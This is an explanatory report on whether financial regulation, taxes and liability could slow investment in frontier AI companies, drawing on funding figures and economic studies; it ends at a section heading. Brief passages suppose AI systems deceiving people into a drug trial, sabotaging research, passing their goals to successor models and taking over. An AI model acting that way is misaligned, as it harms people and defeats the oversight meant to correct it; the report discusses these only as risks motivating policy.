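# Can Financial Regulation Discourage Investment in AI Companies? The Options and the Evidence from Other Industries

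## How frontier AI development is financed

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their main expense is compute, the computing power used to train and run the models. Compute comes from specialised chips in very large data centres. Many of these data centres belong to Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which are known as hyperscalers. Several hyperscalers also train their own frontier models.

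Some people propose slowing AI development through financial measures, such as disclosure duties for companies that sell shares, liability that extends to investors, taxes on computing power, limits on lending and bans on investing. The effect of these measures would depend a good deal on who funds AI now and how easily a developer could replace one source of funding with another.

According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), the four hyperscalers' capital expenditure (spending on buildings, chips and other long-lived equipment) was more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. Together they plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Not all of that is for frontier AI, because the same companies also build data centres for ordinary cloud customers and for their own search, shopping and advertising.

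### Equity, debt and the cost of capital

A company can pay for a data centre with cash from its own business, or it can raise outside money as equity or debt. Equity investors get shares, which rise and fall in value with the company, and are not promised repayment. Lenders are owed interest and repayment whether or not the business does well, so they accept a lower return. Bonds are loans divided into pieces that investors can trade. Private credit is lending by investment funds instead of banks.

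The cost of capital is the yearly return that shareholders and lenders together require. Suppose shareholders supply 80% of a company's money and want 10% a year, while lenders supply 20% and want 5%. Ignoring tax, the cost of capital is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 5% = 9%. Managers normally set their hurdle rate, the minimum return they demand of a project, at or above that level. If a new rule made shareholders insist on 12%, the cost of capital would rise to 10.6%, and a data centre with an expected return of 10% would no longer pass, though one with an expected return of 30% still would.

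Retained profits have a cost too, because shareholders could have taken the money as dividends and invested it elsewhere. But a company can spend its profits without outsiders agreeing to fund it, so rules about investors or lenders can't easily affect that spending.

### Where the money comes from

The hyperscalers' own businesses are the largest source of funding. Murugaboopathy reports in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* that the four hyperscalers and Oracle, another cloud company, generated a record $542.9 billion of operating cash in the first nine months of 2026. Their capital spending over the same months was $556.9 billion, exceeding operating cash for the first time in figures going back to 2011. The five had already cut share buybacks by 83%, and they covered their remaining payouts to shareholders from reserves, borrowing or share sales.

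Developers without a search engine or a cloud business have relied on private share sales, in which a company not yet listed on an exchange sells stock to investors it chooses. OpenAI raised $122 billion this way in March 2026, and Anthropic later raised $65 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding*. Sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings, also buy shares in these sales. Singapore's GIC led an earlier Anthropic funding round, which raised $30 billion from all investors combined.

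In a public offering, anyone may buy shares, and the company must first publish a prospectus, which in the US is usually a Form S-1. The Tech Portal reports that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, raised $75 billion this way in June 2026, or $85.7 billion including extra shares bought by its banks. A listed company can sell more shares later. Meta is seeking up to $95 billion in its largest share sale so far, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic moves toward historic IPO as revenue reaches $16.3B*.

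Bonds fill much of the remaining gap for the hyperscalers. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of bonds in the third quarter alone.

Private credit often funds AI developers through leases. Investment funds set up a separate company, which borrows money, buys chips and rents them to a developer. The rent repays the lenders, and the debt may stay off the developer's balance sheet. Cyprus Mail reports a $40 billion arrangement of this kind between SpaceX and the investment firm Apollo. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, published on a site for investors, describes a similar plan, in which Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for a company that would buy Google's custom AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, a chip supplier, was to support the chips' resale value to protect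 the lenders first in line for repayment. Augment had no confirmation that the deal had closed.

Suppliers also invest in their own customers. After Anthropic's listing, Amazon holds 14.7% of its stock and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Both companies sell Anthropic computing power, resell Claude to their cloud customers and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Hyperscalers receive such investment too. The chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are backing Meta's fundraising, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report. Because some of a supplier's money comes back to it as orders, it may accept a return on the shares that an ordinary investor would refuse, and a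 rule that only made the shares less attractive would deter it less than it would deter other investors.

### Anthropic's share sale and accounts

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share. The offering came to $93.5 billion after the underwriters, the banks that ran the sale, used their option to buy extra shares. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this, and existing shareholders received the rest. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of stock at the same price in a private placement, which brought the total before fees to $119.5 billion. These final figures come from Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026); reports from the day of the listing give lower ones.

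Google and Nvidia each took $10 billion of the placement, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). AMD took $2.5 billion, Microsoft, Broadcom and Micron $1 billion each, and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC $500 million. Google and AMD were partly fulfilling earlier commitments, so the $26 billion total overstates how much new money the listing attracted. Anthropic's stated uses for the proceeds include compute and infrastructure, hiring and keeping staff, and taxes on employees' stock awards. The new shareholders will have little influence over this spending because the seven founders keep 50.1% of the votes on most questions through a special share.

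Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on September 30, before the listing and the placement, according to The Tech Portal. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, that the company had raised $141 billion in total and still had about $131 billion. The listing and the placement increased its cash to $237.2 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s Cash Pile Tops Amazon And Nvidia Combined After Record IPO*. That figure excludes the underwriters' extra shares, which add roughly $12 billion.

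Observer reports, from the amended filing of November 10, that the company had revenue of $33.2 billion and a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Most of the loss, about $94.3 billion, is an accounting charge on convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can swap for shares. If an investor lends $1 billion with the right to take 100 million shares instead, that right is worth $1 billion when the shares are at $10 and $5 billion when they reach $50. Until the swap takes place, the company carries the note as a debt, and accounting rules require it to book the extra $4 billion as a loss, even though it has not paid anyone that money.

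The charge therefore grows when investors value the company more highly. It was $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times. The operating result is a better guide to the business because it excludes such revaluations. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, on revenue of about $17 billion.

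Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of that total, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 30, 2027, and about half falls due by 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. A further $150–175 billion of agreements carry no fixed amounts.

Anthropic could end some of these contracts early. From 2027, for example, it can end its lease of computing power from SpaceX with 90 days' notice, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*. A $110 billion agreement with Amazon lasts until 2036. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report that an earlier draft of the prospectus put expected spending at no less than $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of which Anthropic would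 owe whether or not it used the capacity. That percentage may not apply to the larger total.

On these numbers, Anthropic would feel a shortage of capital more after late 2027 than before. The cash it held before the listing would have covered the first year's commitments nearly twice over, even with no revenue. From late 2027 to the end of 2030, the commitments average about $117 billion a year, while revenue at the pace of the third quarter of 2026 comes to $68 billion a year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reaches a similar figure by a different method, estimating that the five largest contracts alone will cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. To meet these commitments, Anthropic must either keep growing fast or raise more money. It would have full reserves if a new financial rule took effect in 2027, but might not if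 the rule took effect in 2029.

### Companies that can pay from profits

Microsoft did not need to sell shares or bonds to fund its capital spending in the third quarter. It spent $45.2 billion and still had $18.6 billion of free cash flow, the cash left over after that spending, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. Part of the surplus was unplanned, because some outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late and Microsoft spent about $5 billion less than it had forecast.

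A very profitable company may still need outside funding. Alphabet earned $26.2 billion in the same quarter, but its capital spending was 121% of its operating cash flow, which left free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion. Profit stayed positive because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over the years it is used, while the cash is spent upfront. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock as well as its notes.

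The same figures give a rough estimate of how much spending depends on outside money. Most of this construction would have gone ahead even if the capital markets had closed completely. Without raising money or using its reserves, Alphabet would have had to cut that quarter's capital spending by about 17%. Amazon, which spent $75.9 billion against $42.4 billion of operating cash, would have had to cut its spending by about 44%. For the five companies in Murugaboopathy's count, the combined shortfall over nine months was only 2.5%, but that figure assumes that they stopped paying dividends and could pool their cash, which they cannot do.

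### From a rule to a risk

A financial rule affects AI only indirectly, through a series of steps, any of which can fail. The rule makes capital more expensive or scarcer for a developer, the developer then spends less on compute and staff, its models improve more slowly, and the slower pace lowers the risk that AI does serious harm. These effects are separate, so evidence that a rule reduces a company's funding does not establish that it slows AI development or lowers risk.

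The rule may not change the supply of capital much, because other investors replace those who leave. Investors ordered nearly seven times the shares available in Anthropic's offering, during a week when the Nasdaq 100 index fell 4.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut*. Half those orders would still have been more than three times the shares available. The true surplus was probably smaller, since bidders in a popular offering tend to ask for more than they expect to get. Fewer bidders might have lowered the price, but the sale would very likely still have gone ahead.

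A higher cost of capital may also leave spending unchanged. A company with Anthropic's reserves can wait to raise more money, and a company that has signed contracts it cannot cancel will still pay for the chips. The hyperscalers could stop paying dividends before cutting their spending on data centres.

When a developer does cut spending, it may cut something other than research. Tom's Hardware estimates that of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude, and at most 27% went to serving paying customers. Anthropic therefore has a large research budget that could be cut. But it runs its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how the pool is divided, so its managers could protect training and ration customers instead. Rationing would be expensive, because each dollar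 of sales leaves about 85 cents after the cost of serving the customer, and a company short of money might well cut training instead. Either way, the effect would come late, since Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Another developer could also rent whatever capacity Anthropic gave up, so the field as a whole might not slow down even if Anthropic did.

The last step in the argument, that slower development would reduce risk, has support inside the industry. According to Observer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that developers must improve their models more slowly and use the time they gain. However, Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. A rule that applied only to companies with public shareholders could allow a less careful rival to take the lead. Financial pressure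 could also lead a developer to cut safety research before training runs.

Lawmakers can intervene at six points, each with its own instruments.

| Point of intervention | Who or what is there | Instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | A company that sells shares or bonds, such as Anthropic or Meta | Disclosure rules, including what a prospectus must contain |
| Investor | Buyers of shares, such as GIC, Nvidia and the public | Bans on buying; divestment (selling, or refusing to buy, a company's securities because of what it does); liability beyond the sum invested |
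| Lender | Banks, bondholders and private credit funds such as Apollo's | Caps on lending; higher risk weights, which make a bank hold more of its own capital against a loan |
| Insurer | Firms that cover developers and data centres against claims and losses | Compulsory insurance, at a price that rises with the danger; limits on what a policy may cover |
| Equipment | Chips and data centres | A tax on their purchase or ownership |
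| Use | Training runs and the services that developers sell | A tax on the computing power consumed; strict liability, a duty to pay for harm even where the company was not careless |

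## Four views on discouraging investment in AI

Some people who want to tax or restrict AI investment hope to delay more capable models, while others want to protect jobs, raise public money or prevent a financial crash. A measure that serves one of these aims can work against another.

### Five aims

Slower development means that AI models gain new abilities later than they otherwise would. Safer development means that a model of a given ability is less likely to cause serious harm. Extra time can make models safer if developers spend it on testing, but a developer that is short of money may spend less on testing.

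Job losses depend on how many businesses replace staff with AI, which they could keep doing for years after developers stopped training new models. Simon Johnson, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, is mainly concerned about these job losses. He told the Wall Street Journal that a compute tax, a tax on computing power, is "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation". Michel disputes this remark in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*. According to 聯合新聞網's *課徵算力稅 美國主流議題*, a Taiwanese report on the Journal's article, Johnson thinks the tax would weaken companies' incentive to replace tens of thousands of employees with data centres. He also wants the technology industry to create new kinds of work for people. Andrew Yang, a former US presidential candidate, supports the tax for a similar reason. Moneywise's *‘AI is going to gut white-collar employment’*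 quotes him saying "we need to try and preserve jobs".

Some economists would protect jobs through the general tax system instead. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) puts the effective US tax on labour at 25.5% and the tax on software and equipment at 5%, based on work by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo. Closing that gap would make all software and equipment more expensive relative to workers, no matter which company made it. Michel doubts that the gap exists. He argues that the 5% figure mostly reflects deductions that postpone tax, and cites estimates of 17% for labour and between the mid-20s and mid-30s for investment.

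A different group of supporters wants a tax for the public revenue. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, points out that a compute tax could both raise money and slow development, according to 聯合新聞網. But Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, argue that the two goals "pull in opposite directions". Suppose developers spend $100 billion a year on compute. A 5% tax that reduces this spending by 2% raises $4.9 billion and hardly slows development. A 50% tax that reduces it by 95% almost stops development and raises only $2.5 billion.

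Protecting against a financial crash is the aim least related to AI itself. Banks and funds have lent heavily against data centres, and many of these loans depend on rent from a few developers. If regulators made banks hold more capital against the loans, the banks could survive a wave of defaults even if they kept lending as much as before. Such a rule might even keep AI investment higher in the long run, because a crash would cut off developers' funding.

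### Making capital scarcer or dearer

The case for targeting AI developers' funding starts from competition. A developer that slows down alone can lose customers and staff to its rivals, so even managers who would like more time keep going. Keeping up requires more money than most developers earn. Anthropic's yearly purchase commitments, for example, will soon exceed its current revenue, and unless sales grow quickly, investors must supply the difference. A measure that made financing more expensive for every developer at once would slow them together, without any company having to trust its rivals to slow down too.

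The government could do this through existing agencies. In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission already reviews prospectuses, bank regulators decide how much capital banks must hold, and the Internal Revenue Service collects taxes. None of them would have to judge whether a particular model is dangerous, a hard technical question that regulators have little experience with.

Economists make a similar argument about automation. Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax*, describes a paper by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas in which companies are caught in an automation arms race that they cannot stop on their own, even when they know it will hurt them. Falk and Tsoukalas propose a Pigouvian tax, which is a tax equal to the harm an activity does to others. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, apply the same reasoning more widely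 and include "systemic risks from rapid frontier development" among the costs that AI can shift onto other people.

In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a survey for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Asad Ramzanali (2026) writes that taxes can "discourage layoffs and speculative investment" and check the power of large companies. He starts with existing tax breaks. States exempt data centres from sales tax and reduce their property taxes, while federal rules let companies deduct the cost of equipment faster than it wears out. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. A government could therefore discourage some investment by no longer subsidising it. Gordon and Patel report that Senator Ron Wyden has proposed limiting the tax benefits for new data centres and adding an excise tax to help affected workers and communities.

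The $75 billion covers everything the five companies do, not only AI. Without Nvidia's share it comes to about $68 billion, a little under a tenth of what the other four plan to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026. Ending the tax breaks would make some projects unprofitable, but most of the spending could probably continue. Ramzanali lists 34 taxes and related measures but doesn't recommend any particular one.

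A tax on equipment can have much the same effect as a higher cost of capital. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and earns $1 billion a year, a return of 10%. A 15% tax on the purchase raises the cost to $11.5 billion and lowers the return to 8.7%. A company that requires a return of at least 9% would now reject the project, just as it would have rejected the untaxed project if its shareholders had begun to demand 11%.

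Other writers want a tax that falls only on large-scale AI research. One of them, felipecalerof, argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that the timing of a slowdown matters as much as its length. Time is most useful in what the essay calls a critical window, when models are advanced enough to help researchers study a danger but are not yet very dangerous themselves. A six-month pause before the window could be wasted, because chips and algorithms would keep improving and developers would catch up quickly once it ended. A restriction that lasted through the window, and that the government could tighten or relax, would give researchers more time when they could use it.

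The essay therefore recommends a yearly cap on each company's research compute, a rising tax on use below the cap, and a separate cap on single training runs. The tax suits harms that grow gradually, because the most valuable work can continue while the rest becomes too expensive. The caps suit harms that appear suddenly once a model passes some threshold. But felipecalerof is unsure whether a slowdown will ever be desirable, and expects less from measures that affect only money. Lower revenue would weaken the cycle in which sales attract investment and investment pays for research, but it would not directly control what the models can do.

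A general rise in the cost of capital would also affect companies unequally, because OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on outside money than Alphabet does. Higher costs could slow the smaller companies and leave Google's research almost unaffected. The leading developer might then change while the field advanced at much the same pace.

### Making developers pay for harm

Advocates of liability want the companies that build dangerous AI systems to pay for the damage those systems cause. They do not think the government should decide how much investment AI receives, and would accept whatever level results from making companies liable.

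Gabriel Weil's 2024 essay *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. The law already holds people strictly liable for injuries caused by their blasting or their tigers, however careful they were. Ordinary negligence law is narrower, because the victim must show that the defendant neglected an established precaution. If a developer runs all the standard tests and a criminal still uses its model for an enormous fraud, the victims will probably get nothing from the developer, possibly even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

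Weil prefers liability to detailed safety rules because nobody yet knows which precautions are sufficient. Developers understand their models better than regulators do. If they had to pay for whatever went wrong, they would have a reason to look for precautions that regulators hadn't thought of, or to delay a release until they found some.

He expects this to have little effect on the pace of development as long as the benefits far exceed the risks. Suppose a model has one chance in a thousand of causing $100 billion of damage in a year. The expected cost is $100 million, which is trivial for a company with $68 billion of revenue. If the chance is one in ten, the expected cost is $10 billion, and shareholders will want to know what the managers are doing about it. Investment would fall most at the companies investors thought most dangerous, whereas a general rise in the cost of capital would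 affect careful and careless developers alike.

The reasoning fails for damage so large that the company could not pay for it. Once a company is bankrupt, further harm costs its owners nothing. Weil therefore proposes extra damages for near misses, meaning incidents that did limited harm but could easily have become catastrophes. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives people into taking part. The company would pay for the injuries and also for the larger danger the incident revealed. Weil acknowledges that this deters companies only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. He also accepts that liability will not fund safety research that benefits everyone, and that a race between companies may distort their decisions anyway.

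The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has a bill ready for US states to adopt. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, caused more than $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The institute says the aim is to give developers "a powerful incentive to make their models safe before release" (*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, 2026).

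Most of the developers' backers would owe nothing under this bill. It exempts passive investors, lenders and companies that only supply computing power. An investor would be liable only if it had day-to-day authority over how the developer builds, tests or releases its models. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, but under that wording they would probably not have to pay for harm caused by Claude. Google would still be liable for its own models. Shareholders could still lose what they had invested, which might lower the price they would pay for shares, but it would take a different law to make them lose more.

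### Regulating developers directly

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written by a group of forecasters, described four ways to slow AI development by regulating the developers themselves. The proposals followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI research. The forecasters' main concern is existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently takes control from people.

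The simplest option is a temporary pause. The government would order developers to use all their compute to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training. The pause is proposed as a stopgap while the government prepares something better.

A longer-lasting rule would set minimum shares of compute for certain uses. Developers might have to devote at least 70% to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access to the companies would check the figures. Since auditors could not easily tell safety research from other research, developers would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that used its safety compute to improve its products would therefore be giving the improvements to its competitors.

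Instead of setting minimum shares, the government could limit which models developers may use for AI research. Developers already use AI to write code and run experiments, and under this rule they could use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule would have little effect if AI contributed little to research, but it would slow research much more if AI began to speed it up greatly, which is when the authors think haste is most dangerous. It would also delay when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to serve its own ends.

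Ideally, the authors would cap risk. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period leads to an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below a legal limit. As an illustration, they suppose that development at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that a good system of assessment could reduce this to about 40% while the US stayed ahead of China. With three frontier companies, a 40% total risk works out to roughly 1% per company per month. They admit that this limit is enormously high. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

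These rules would leave managers less freedom than a shortage of money does. A company with less money might limit the computing power it gives customers in order to protect its research. Under a 70% minimum, it would have to do the opposite. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic devoted at most 27% of its compute spending to paying customers, so the company would have to more than double that share. Its revenue might rise if enough customers wanted the extra capacity. Development could then slow while investors did well, and total investment might not fall.

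A limit on risk would also give companies a reason to choose safer methods. The AI Futures Project calls the pace of progress "an imperfect proxy" for what matters. If a company discovers that a model is trying to pass on its own goals to its successor, slowing down may help, but withdrawing the model is most important. Some safer designs are less efficient and need more compute. A risk limit rewards developers for adopting them, while a compute tax or an expensive loan makes them harder to afford.

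The team has doubts about its own proposals. Most of the extra time gained from fixed shares would come early, when models are less capable and the time is less useful. Risk assessments depend on competent assessors who can resist pressure from the companies, and a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a developer it disliked. The team's members also disagree about whether the government should begin slowing development aggressively now. They are confident only that it should do so by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They mention taxes as a possible way to enforce such limits, but do not propose restricting investment.

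### Leaving investment alone

Opponents of these measures think the main danger is losing the benefits AI could bring. In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, Ostertag (2026) points to productivity, the amount workers produce per hour. The Congressional Budget Office expects it to grow by 1.4% a year from 2025 to 2035, while in the 1960s it often grew by more than 3%. Over ten years, annual growth of 1.4% raises output per hour by about 15%, and growth of 3% raises it by about 34%. AI may not make up that difference, but Ostertag expects it to be central to any recovery in productivity growth. A compute tax would raise the cost of AI for every business that uses it, and small companies could least afford the increase.

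The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* compares the proposal to a cigarette tax. Governments tax cigarettes to reduce smoking, but people use computing power to develop medicines, translate languages and solve engineering problems. A tax that reduced every kind of AI use would discourage these uses, whether or not they put anyone out of work.

In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Brian Albrecht (2026) gives the economic theory behind this objection. Compute is an intermediate good, meaning that businesses buy it to make other things. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that a government that needs revenue should normally tax final goods rather than intermediate ones. If a tax makes computing more expensive, a drug company may return to slower laboratory methods that use more labour and materials. The country then gets fewer medicines from the same resources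 and has less to redistribute. Data centres are also capital, and Albrecht argues that when capital can easily move or shrink, workers end up paying taxes on it through lower wages.

He adds that taxable compute would be hard to define in practice, because the same kind of chip can train a language model or render video game graphics. Companies would relabel their work to escape a narrow definition, while a broad one would tax almost everything with a processor.

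Albrecht agrees with Johnson that the tax would slow automation, but disagrees about whether that is desirable. His theory concerns the most efficient way to raise revenue, and it does not rule out a tax on an input whose use harms other people. He accepts such corrective taxes in principle, but thinks that AI may bring uncounted benefits as well as harms, in which case a subsidy might be as justified as a tax. Bayesian Investor's *Compute Tax* (2026), a reply to him, concedes that the tax would have significant economic costs, but holds that avoiding ruin will soon matter more than increasing wealth. Economic theory cannot settle this disagreement without an estimate of how likely ruin is.

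The opponents mostly deny that AI poses a problem for jobs or public finances. Ostertag cites an estimate that at most 8% of jobs are at high risk of automation. ITIF calculates that tax revenue would decline only if workers' share of national income, about 57%, fell by 5 percentage points in a single year. That share has fallen by about 0.1% a year over the past 73 years. These figures describe earlier technologies, so they offer little reassurance to someone who expects AI to replace workers much faster.

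In *Regulating AI Development*, a paper from Stanford's Hoover Institution, Steven Koonin (2026) objects to restraint on AI development in general. He argues that inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant but cannot tell from outside whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or forecasting the weather. He also argues that countries will abandon agreements that weaken them militarily or economically, and that doctors, farmers and software developers will press their governments to lift any limits. He would still require developers to document their models' abilities and failures for a government body.

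He sees merit in supervising developers much as examiners supervise banks, through continuous contact and confidential reports. But he thinks supervisors would have less leverage over AI developers than over banks, and none over developers abroad. Banks obey their supervisors because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI developer needs none of these, and could move abroad or publish its models. But frontier developers depend on large capital markets, and few countries could have supplied the sum that Anthropic raised when it listed. A government might therefore have more influence over a developer's funding than over its research, at least until the developer could fund itself.

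### Where the views differ on the facts

Some of the disagreement is about values. No study of another industry can determine how much economic growth is worth giving up for a lower chance of catastrophe. But the views also depend on predictions about how companies and investors behave, and evidence from other industries can test these:

1. Would dearer capital slow AI development? Supporters of a financial brake assume that developers would reduce their research, though a developer could also draw on its reserves or serve fewer customers.
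2. Does refusing to invest make capital dearer? It does so only if the remaining investors demand a higher return before they buy the shares that others have given up.
3. Do disclosure rules reduce investment? Investors who learn of a danger may sell, but they may also decide that other people will bear most of the harm.
4. Does liability for harm deter investors? Weil expects it to affect the more dangerous developers most, while limited liability and bankruptcy could weaken the effect on exactly those companies.
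5. Would taxes on computing power reduce frontier training? Johnson and Albrecht agree that a tax would slow automation, but everyday use of AI might fall a good deal more than training does.
6. Would rules for banks, insurers and funds cut off lending? Developers might borrow from private credit funds instead, or turn to suppliers such as Nvidia.
7. Do outright bans on investment work? A ban removes a source of money completely if the government can enforce it, but buyers whom the ban does not cover could take over the business.
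8. Would the investment move to other countries? Ostertag expects a compute tax to send it abroad, and names Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as places that already attract data centres. Bayesian Investor replies that data centres take years to move, which might be long enough for a temporary slowdown.

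## Whether dearer capital would slow AI development

Economists have a standard way to estimate how much less computing power AI developers would buy if raising money cost more. Studies of other industries show how far managers' actual decisions differ from such estimates.

### The yearly cost of a chip

A company that owns a chip bears two costs each year. It ties up money on which its investors expect a return, and the chip loses part of its value. Economists call the total the user cost of capital:

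c = p(r + d)

Here c is the yearly cost, p is the chip's price, r is the required return and d is the share of its value that the chip loses in a year. Buying the chip is worthwhile if it earns at least c a year.

If a chip costs $30,000 and loses 25% of its value a year, and investors require a 10% return, owning it costs $30,000 × 0.35 = $10,500 a year. If they require 11%, it costs $10,800, which is 2.9% more. A power station loses perhaps 4% of its value a year, so the same change raises its yearly cost from 14% to 15% of its price, an increase of 7.1%. More expensive capital therefore discourages buying chips less than buying long-lived assets, because most of the yearly cost of owning a chip is its loss of value, which doesn't depend on the return investors require.

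Economists estimate how much a higher cost reduces investment by using an elasticity, the percentage by which companies reduce their equipment when its yearly cost rises by 1%. Robert Chirinko, Steven Fazzari and Andrew Meyer (1999), in *How Responsive Is Business Capital Formation to Its User Cost?*, estimated the elasticity at about 0.25 from the accounts of more than 4,000 US companies between 1981 and 1991. Kevin Hassett and Glenn Hubbard later surveyed the research and put it between 0.5 and 1. The table applies the lowest and highest estimates to a rise in the required return from 10% to 11%.

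| Asset | Rise in yearly cost | Fall in equipment owned, elasticity 0.25 | Fall in equipment owned, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip losing 25% a year | 2.9% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Power station losing 4% a year | 7.1% | 1.8% | 7.1% |

While a company is growing, its purchases fall by a larger percentage than the number of chips it uses. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, must replace 25,000 this year and wants to finish the year with 150,000, so it plans to buy 75,000. If more expensive capital lowers its target by 2.9%, it buys about 70,700, a cut of 5.7%. The hyperscalers' spending is growing so fast that they would hardly notice a cut of that size. The required return would have to rise from 10% to 13.5% at the higher elasticity, or to 24% at the lower one, to reduce the number of chips in use by 10%.

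The calculation ignores tax and assumes that chip prices stay the same. If orders weakened, Nvidia could offset the whole effect of the extra percentage point by cutting its prices 2.8%. The calculation also assumes that a chip loses value at a steady 25% a year, which is too fast for the present shortage. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that prices for older Nvidia chips at CoreWeave, which rents them out, rose 30% to 50% in a single quarter. If chips lost only 10% of their value a year, the extra percentage point would raise their yearly cost by 5%.

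The shortage also weakens the effect of more expensive capital. CoreWeave's chief executive says the company is "largely sold out through 2027", and Oracle has 97.9% of its AI chips in use and is renewing expiring contracts at prices 20% higher, according to Thoelcke. While buyers are waiting for capacity, a higher cost of capital may drive away only those at the back of the queue, in which case chipmakers would sell as many chips as before.

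### How managers respond

Managers do not follow the formula closely. *Corporate Discount Rates*, by Niels Gormsen and Kilian Huber, uses hurdle rates that managers mentioned in calls with investors from 2002 onwards. When a company's cost of capital rose by one percentage point, its hurdle rate rose by only about 0.3 points on average. That reduces the 2.9% increase in a chip's yearly cost to about 0.9%. Hurdle rates were also usually well above the cost of capital, so many companies were already rejecting projects that their investors would have accepted.

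Steven Sharpe and Gustavo Suarez surveyed more than 500 chief financial officers in 2012. Only 16% said they would invest less if their borrowing costs rose by one percentage point, and another 15% said it would take a rise of up to two points. Many of those who expected no change said they had enough cash of their own. Companies that expected fast sales growth were less sensitive to interest rates, and AI developers also expect fast growth. But the survey measured intentions at a time when borrowing was very cheap. Managers who wouldn't cut investment if rates rose from 4% to 5% might do so if rates rose from 9% to 12%.

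Share prices affect investment more at companies that need to sell shares. In *When Does the Market Matter?* (2003), Malcolm Baker, Jeremy Stein and Jeffrey Wurgler ranked listed US companies from 1980 to 1999 by how much they depended on new equity. A company ranked high if it had low cash flow, little cash in reserve, small dividends and heavy debts. Investment by the most dependent fifth was almost three times as sensitive to share prices as investment by the least dependent fifth.

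High share prices can reflect a company's good prospects, which would justify investment anyway. To check for this, the three economists looked at how the shares performed afterwards. Heavy investment tended to precede poor returns, especially at equity-dependent companies, which suggests that these companies had invested partly because their shares were overpriced. By the economists' measure of equity dependence, OpenAI would probably rank as dependent. Anthropic would have too a few years ago, but its large cash reserve now lowers its dependence on that measure.

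### The telecoms crash

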